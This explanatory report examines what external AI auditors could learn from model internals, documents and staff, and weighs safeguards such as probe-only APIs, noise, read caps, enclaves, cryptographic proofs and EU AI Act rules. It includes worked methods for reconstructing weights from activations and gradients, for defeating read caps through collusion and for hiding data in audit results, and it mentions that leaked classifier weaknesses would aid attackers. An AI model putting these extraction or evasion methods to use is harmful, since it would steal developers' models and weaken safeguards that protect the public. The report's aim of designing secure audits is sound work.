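A rival would still need computing power to use what it learned, and some methods only bring large gains in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models. The design might make a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. With these numbers, a small company that stole the idea would save 9 per cent of its computing power, while a large one would save 75 per cent.

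A method like that is also hard to discover independently, because a small experiment would make it look barely worthwhile, so a large competitor would gain a good deal just from learning that it works at scale. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, so they could have missed most of this benefit, and model recipes may matter more than their comparison suggests. The evidence doesn't show whether data or training methods are worth more to a leading developer, but either is probably worth far more than a model's exact width.

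### Hidden reasoning, prompts and safety classifiers

Hidden reasoning is valuable because rivals can train on it directly. The campaign that OpenAI stopped in July 2026 shows that someone was willing to use thousands of accounts to get it. Hidden reasoning probably becomes less valuable as open-weight models improve, because anyone can run those models and read their reasoning in full. Developers already let some evaluators see this material. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning for ten business days before its release.

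System prompts are usually worth less. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in 2024, and users have extracted many others by asking for them. A company can also rewrite a leaked prompt in an afternoon, but it can't redo a training run that quickly. A prompt may be more valuable to a small company that builds its product on someone else's model, because the prompt can contain much of that company's own work.

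A competitor could save some research by using a good safety classifier's design, but people who want to get past the classifier have the most to gain from knowing its weaknesses. Trade secret law is a poor fit for safety classifiers because it protects information for its commercial value, while a leak would mainly harm the public. A developer can have good reason to withhold a classifier's known weaknesses even if they have little commercial value.

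### Unreleased capabilities

Knowing what an unreleased model can do could help a competitor time its own launch or choose what to work on. Customers can measure most of its capabilities once the model is on sale, so the secret may last only weeks. It lasts longer for models the developer uses internally and never sells.

Auditors can learn a lot about such capabilities from documents alone. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this with its own tests of the model.

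Developers have recently published some of this information themselves. OpenAI released the pre-training loss of 13 models, including an internal one, measured on text from its own codebase, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that its loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Competitors can tell from the figures that OpenAI found something that works, but not what it is.

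Compute allocation is similar. Anthropic describes compute information as commercially sensitive, yet its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. A broad breakdown gives the public useful information without showing rivals which experiments received the most resources.

### What each kind of access would expose

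The table compares what outsiders can already get with what an auditor could gain from internals and from documents or staff.

| Asset | What outsiders can already get | What logits, activations and gradients add | What documents and staff add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Imitations of the model's behaviour | The last layer from logits, up to a change of coordinates; possibly every layer from activations or gradients on both sides of each matrix | Nothing, unless the auditor gets the files |
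| Architecture | Designs of open-weight models, and a rough size for the closed one | Exact width from logits; width and depth from hidden states | The full design and the changes that failed |
| Training data | Public text and some memorised passages | Usually little, but saved training gradients can reveal text | Sources, filters and proportions |
| Training methods and hyperparameters | Published research | Almost nothing | Settings, experimental results and failed attempts |
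| Hidden reasoning | Summaries and approximate versions | Sometimes a way to reconstruct withheld text | Stored transcripts |
| System prompts | Prompts that developers publish or users extract | Sometimes a way to reconstruct the prompt | The exact wording |
| Safety classifiers | Which requests they block | If they come from the classifier itself, help in finding inputs that get past it | Design and known weaknesses |
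| Unreleased capabilities | Whatever the developer announces | More precise test results | Benchmark scores and release plans |

For hidden reasoning and unreleased capabilities, ordinary queries are enough if the developer shows the reasoning and grants access before release.

Activations reveal some of the architecture without any calculation. An auditor who receives the hidden state after every layer of Llama 3 70B gets 80 lists of 8,192 numbers for each token, which show the model's depth and width. If the auditor also receives activations from inside the layers, those show the size of the feed-forward steps. For a closed model this would be new information, but the auditor still wouldn't learn why the developer chose those dimensions or how it trained the model.

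### What auditors learn from documents and staff

In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw a private version of the company's risk report, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

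METR reports that some of Anthropic's redactions of the key evidence were hard to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect. The descriptions of METR's sources don't mention activations or gradients. An audit can therefore expose a good deal of commercially sensitive information without access to a model's internals.

How much an audit exposes depends on its subject. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review but removed nothing. That review was also much lighter, and the reviewers may have left out sensitive details themselves. The contrast still suggests that documents about how a model behaves are easier to share than documents about how a company does its research.

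Redactions are only indirect evidence of value, because Anthropic may have withheld material that a competitor could hardly use. There is also no comparable audit in which a developer gave outsiders extensive activations and gradients and then had to decide what they could publish. METR's experience therefore doesn't prove that documents are generally more dangerous than numerical access.

Training methods are probably easier to learn from documents than from a model's internals. Suppose a developer trains on 40 per cent code, 35 per cent web pages and 25 per cent synthetic problems, and halves the learning rate for the final stage. An auditor who reads this in a document can remember it and repeat it in one sentence. No activation or input gradient contains those figures, and nobody has published a reliable way to calculate them from a finished model's internals. They would be useful even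 to a rival building a larger model with a different architecture.

Weights, however, are more exposed through activations or gradients, which may be enough to calculate them, than through interviews, because nobody can describe billions of weights aloud. A developer can watch for the large transfers of data that copying weights would require. It can't detect a leaked data recipe that way, because the recipe might fit in a short note or in someone's memory.

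The law protects some of what auditors remember. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a US jury instruction, says that information an employee has memorised can be a trade secret. But the Directive excludes experience and skills that employees gain in the normal course of work. If the same distinction applied to auditors, the exact proportions of a dataset could be protected, while a general sense of which research ideas tend to work might not be.

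An evaluator's own knowledge is often hard to separate from a developer's trade secrets, especially when the evaluator also builds models. In October 2026, Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work. Hugging Face also develops SmolLM, a family of open-source models, according to Lambert's lecture. Its staff could publish everything about their own training methods, but they would have to leave out what they had learned at Anthropic.

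Developers can offer internals and documents separately. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to a model from information about it, although their highest access level combines white-box access with comprehensive information. An auditor checking whether a model recognises safety tests may need activations but not the learning rate or the list of data sources, while one estimating how fast a company's research is advancing needs internal records and interviews but may not need gradients. Refusing activations to the first auditor would do little to protect a developer's training methods, because activations reveal almost nothing about them.

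## How far safeguards limit what auditors could take away

A developer that lets an auditor study activations can still control which numbers leave its servers. Someone who collects enough of a weight matrix's raw inputs and outputs can calculate the matrix, so under the strictest controls the auditor receives only results calculated from the activations. The auditor then has less freedom to explore.

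### Returning scores instead of activations

Many tests use a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a hidden state, such as whether the model is lying. The simplest kind multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds the results. With weights of (1, −1), the hidden states (2, 1) and (5, 4) both score 1, so the score alone doesn't reveal the activations. An auditor who ran 3,000 queries through one lie detector on the largest LLaMA model would take away 3,000 scores instead of about 25 million activations.

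An auditor who can keep changing the probe can get around this. A second probe with weights (1, 0) gives a score of 2, and from the two scores the auditor can work out that the hidden state is (2, 1). For a model with a width of 8,192, this takes 8,192 probes. The developer therefore has to limit the number of different probes at each layer as well as the number of scores. With a limit of 100 probes, the auditor can learn at most 100 weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, however many prompts they send.

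The main drawback of giving auditors probe scores without the activations is that a probe finds only what the auditor already suspects. Auditors also can't examine the activations that produced a surprising score. A lie detector, for example, might be responding to the topic of the question rather than to lying, and this is easier to notice with the activations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests having an AI model summarise or analyse documents that are too sensitive to share directly. That could keep a training recipe out of the auditor's notes, but the auditor would have to trust the summary, even if it came from the developer's own model that was being audited.

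### Noise, rounding and a choice of layers

Adding noise to activations slows a thief down but doesn't stop one who can average over many readings. Suppose a matrix has 8,192 inputs, the inputs vary independently, and the developer adds noise as large as the outputs themselves. After N tokens, the error in each calculated weight, as a share of a typical weight, is about

√(8,192 / N)

Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 819,000 tokens, or 1,640 answers of 500 tokens. An automated audit could easily produce that much text. But for one of the large feed-forward matrices in Llama 3 70B, the thief would have to extract more than 23 billion outputs, 100 times the number of weights in the matrix. Noise is therefore much more effective when combined with a limit on outgoing data.

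Noise can hinder an auditor more than it hinders a thief, because an auditor often needs to judge a single answer. Suppose truthful answers score 0 on a probe and lies score 2, and the auditor counts anything above 1 as a lie. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would make the auditor misclassify 16 per cent of answers. Rounding acts like a small amount of noise, so it hinders the auditor less but also protects the developer less.

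Restricting an audit to one layer in the middle of the model is often a better compromise. The auditor then never has both the inputs and the outputs of any matrix, and Goyal and colleagues got most of the benefit of activations from a single layer. To choose the layer, the server could test the auditor's probe at all 80 layers of Llama 3 70B and return only the 80 accuracy figures. With activations from only one layer, the auditor could not trace how a behaviour develops from layer to layer, which some investigations need.

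### A cap on readings

A developer could also let the auditor record a matrix's inputs and outputs, but end the recording before there are enough readings to solve for the weights. In the earlier two-by-two example, the first token gave the equation a + 2b = 4. The weights (2, 1) fit, but so do (4, 0) and (0, 2).

A feed-forward entry matrix in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, an attacker has 4,000 equations for the 8,192 unknowns in each row. That leaves 4,192 undetermined per row, or about 120 million in total, just over half of the matrix's 235 million weights. The cap would allow a test that keeps one token from each of 3,000 queries, but an auditor who wanted every token would reach it after eight answers of 500 tokens.

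Three colluding accounts with 4,000 tokens each could easily defeat the cap, since their combined 12,000 tokens would be more than enough. A thief could do the same by stealing files from three honest auditors. The developer therefore has to count everyone's readings of a matrix together and carry the count over to later versions of the model that keep nearly the same weights.

Prior knowledge of the model also weakens the cap. Suppose a rival has the weights of an earlier version that differ from the current ones by 10 per cent. The rival can change them just enough to fit the 4,000 readings. If the differences are spread evenly over all directions, this reduces the error to about 7 per cent.

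A cap can fail completely if the developer fine-tuned a public model with LoRA, which makes only a low-rank change to each matrix. An attacker can subtract the public matrix's contribution from each reading and so isolate the change, M. If M has rank one, a single activation reading y = Mx and a single gradient reading z = Mᵀg are enough:

M = yzᵀ / (g · y)

Let the rows of M be (2, 4) and (1, 2). With x = (1, 0) and g = (1, 0), the attacker reads y = Mx = (2, 1) and z = Mᵀg = (2, 4). Multiplying y by zᵀ gives the rows (4, 8) and (2, 4), and dividing these by g · y, which is 2, gives M exactly. This M has rank 1, so one reading of each kind is enough. A change of rank 16 takes 16 readings of each kind, so a cap of 4,000 would offer no protection. A developer in this position should avoid giving out both activations and gradients for the same matrix.

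Even without prior knowledge, an attacker may not need all 8,192 directions. If a model's activations vary mainly along 3,000 of them, 4,000 readings could be enough for a copy that works on ordinary text. The developer should measure how many directions the activations mainly vary along before setting the cap.

A fixed projection limits what auditors can learn without the need to count tokens. The server multiplies every hidden state by the same secret table and returns, say, 1,000 combinations of its 8,192 entries. Auditors never see the other 7,192 dimensions, however many tokens they collect and however many of them collude. But the projection also makes probes less accurate. If lies and truths were six standard deviations apart in the full activations, a probe would get about 0.1 per cent of answers wrong. A random projection to 1,000 numbers would reduce the gap to about 2.1 standard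 deviations and raise the error rate to about 15 per cent, assuming the other variation is equal in all directions.

### Running the auditor's code

The developer can run the auditor's program on the activations and return only the results, instead of sending the activations themselves. Research APIs like those Casper and colleagues propose work this way. A dishonest auditor could still write a program that hides information in its results. A 64-bit number can hold four 16-bit weights, so a report with 1,000 such numbers could contain 4,000 weights. At that rate, stealing a model with 70 billion weights would take 17.5 billion numbers, which anyone would notice, but the model's width would fit into a single number.

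Rounding each result to three digits removes most of the room for hiding data in it and rarely harms an audit. Files are harder to check. A trained probe for a model with a width of 8,192 is a list of 8,192 numbers, the same length as one row of many of the model's weight matrices. A reviewer who saw only the file might not be able to tell whether it contained a probe or a row of weights.

Casper and colleagues also describe a "flexible query API", which lets auditors write and test their code on a mock model and mock data before the developer runs it on the real ones. Auditors can fix their mistakes before submitting the code, so the developer has fewer programs to review. But the mock model has to resemble the real one closely enough for the code to work, which may mean revealing the real model's dimensions. The mock model also won't have the real model's faults. An auditor looking for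 unexpected behaviour needs to examine the real model, form a guess, and look again. If the developer reviews the code at each step, an afternoon's work could take weeks.

On-site work allows faster exploration. An auditor in a secure room could view many activations on a screen but remember almost none of them. Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries use, including escorts, background checks, accounts that expire automatically, and records of which files each visitor opened. They also suggest limiting each auditor to the information needed for their task.

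The developer's staff also have to set up and supervise all this. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees with the right experience may not have time. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the audit and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from the beginning.

### Enclaves, disguised weights and proofs

A secure enclave is a part of a processor whose memory the hardware shields from all other software, including the operating system. The developer could load the model and the auditor could load the tests, and neither would see the other's material. The enclave would output only results that both had agreed on.

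In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered all the first-layer weights of a small network with 11 inputs from an Intel SGX enclave by watching which parts of memory the program used. The attack requires control of the machine's operating system, so the danger is greater if the enclave runs on the auditor's computer than on the developer's. An enclave also can't make an unsafe result safe to release, such as activations from both sides of a matrix. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still need all the parties to be online at the same time.

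A developer could also give the auditor a disguised copy of the weights. TaylorMLP does this by replacing some of a model's weights with coefficients from a mathematical series that gives the same outputs. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recovered the original weights from these coefficients, which TaylorMLP's designers had thought nobody could do. They argue that designers should define exactly what an attacker must not be able to do and then prove that their scheme prevents it, as cryptographers do. Even if nobody could reverse the disguise, the auditor would still have a working copy of the model. TaylorMLP makes that copy up to eight times slower, but a rival could still use it to train a faster model.

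An auditor who receives only a score has to trust that the developer ran the right model. With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that the score came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. The developer could also use one to show that the audited model is the one customers get, and not a better-behaved substitute.

The difficulty is that full proofs are slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that they typically take at least 1,000 times as long as the calculation they check, and that one existing system needs about 15 minutes for a single query to a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving 3,000 queries one after another would take about 31 days.

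Anchuri and colleagues cut this to milliseconds by checking only a small sample of the calculation. The developer first commits to every activation, using a cryptographic method that makes later changes detectable. The auditor then picks an output at random and traces a random path back to the input, checking that each neuron's value follows from the weights and activations that feed into it. The method worked on image classifiers and on Llama 2 7B, and several attempts to forge a convincing set of activations failed. But its formal guarantee covers only substituted models that behave very differently, so a lightly fine-tuned one might go undetected.

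This faster method also gives up secrecy. To check one neuron with 8,192 inputs, the auditor has to see all 8,192 of its weights, which form a complete row of a matrix. Enough checks would reveal the whole matrix. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that the method exposes information about the model and discuss ways to add zero-knowledge protection. For now, a developer has to choose between slow proofs that keep the weights secret and fast ones that reveal some of them.

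### Contracts and clean teams

Contracts are the main protection for anything an auditor can remember, but the developer can enforce them only if it learns of a breach. A stronger arrangement limits how many people know the secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. If only two of six auditors see the training recipe, the other four can't leak it, but they have to sign conclusions based on evidence they haven't seen.

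The European Commission's rules for cases that may end in a fine include a detailed version of this safeguard. A developer accused of breaking the AI Act may need to see evidence that contains other companies' secrets. The Commission will normally show the unredacted documents only to named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the developer's company. The rules don't forbid these people from later joining the developer or a competitor, but if they do so during the investigation or in the three years after it, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

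Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the temptation to leak. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, and for a waiting period when people move between AI companies and auditing firms. A long enough wait would make much of what they remember obsolete, but it would also discourage some of the few people qualified to do the work.

Penalties from outside the contract may matter more. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing in the United States, where auditors must register with an oversight board and regulators can punish misuse of confidential information. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without such a body, a developer's main remedies are to sue the auditor and refuse to work with it again.

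### What European rules require

The AI Act gives regulators powers of access. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has collected is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. It may also do so when investigating a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. A request for access must state its purpose, legal basis, a deadline and the possible fines.

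The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Those requests used its power to request information, which is separate from its power to access a model.

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets, including source code. The Commission's July 2026 regulation also requires outside experts to maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. A developer can object to an expert who doesn't meet the legal criteria, and the Commission can dismiss one who fails to protect confidential information.

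The same regulation limits the technical safeguards a developer can use against the Commission. The developer must not impose constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation, so a read cap that made a justified test impossible would probably be unlawful. The Commission may also order the developer to switch off any logging that tracks the Commission's access. Without those logs, the developer couldn't review what left its servers. A counter that recorded only how many numbers left the servers would reveal less about the Commission's tests, but the Commission might be able to have that switched off too.

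Private evaluators rely on the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute and Apollo Research disagreed about whether its list of activations, gradients and logits applies to external evaluators. The final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), supports the Institute's view that it does. The list appears in a passage about evaluation teams in general, and the next passage requires adequate access for independent external evaluators under the same terms.

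But the list applies only "as appropriate", and developers must take security risks into account. The Code doesn't specify which kind of gradient it means. A developer also doesn't have to appoint external evaluators if its model is about as safe as an existing one, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Any evaluators it appoints must have security procedures and agree to protect confidential information. The developer, in turn, may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their permission. An auditor who wants deep access may have to give that permission so that the developer can check what information the auditor is taking away.

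Charnock and colleagues try to pin down "appropriate" with three access levels, which they match to three standards the Code mentions:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text and reasoning from several versions, including a helpful-only one | System prompt, broad outline of the training data, details of safety measures | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
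| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, fine-tuning and the safety classifiers' responses | Also detailed test methods and the settings used to run the model | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also all activations, gradients and logits | Also the detailed make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Beyond the state of the art |

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach and AL1 is the minimum the Code allows. On this reading, a developer could often comply without showing anyone an activation. The levels are their interpretation, though, and the Code itself defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of the risk assessment. If a test can't work without activations, it seems weak to refuse them because developers don't usually share them.

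The rules may change as evaluators begin to work inside companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on such "embedded evaluations".

### Outside evaluators who have had deeper access

The clearest documented case of outsiders receiving technical internals involves safety classifiers. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their classifiers to test, along with classifier scores, details of the safeguards' design and lists of known weaknesses. That information would help an attacker get past the safeguards, but a rival would learn little from it about building the main model. Both recipients are government bodies, so their experience may not show how developers would treat a private auditor.

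According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. The largest step since then is METR's work inside Anthropic, but METR doesn't mention activations in its accounts of the evidence it used. The published terms also don't mention caps on how much evaluators can read, limits on probes or reviews of outgoing data.

Charnock and colleagues report no leak by an evaluator. This is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because so few evaluators have had anything valuable to leak. It is even weaker evidence that the technical limits on activations and gradients work, since none of these arrangements is known to have tested those limits.
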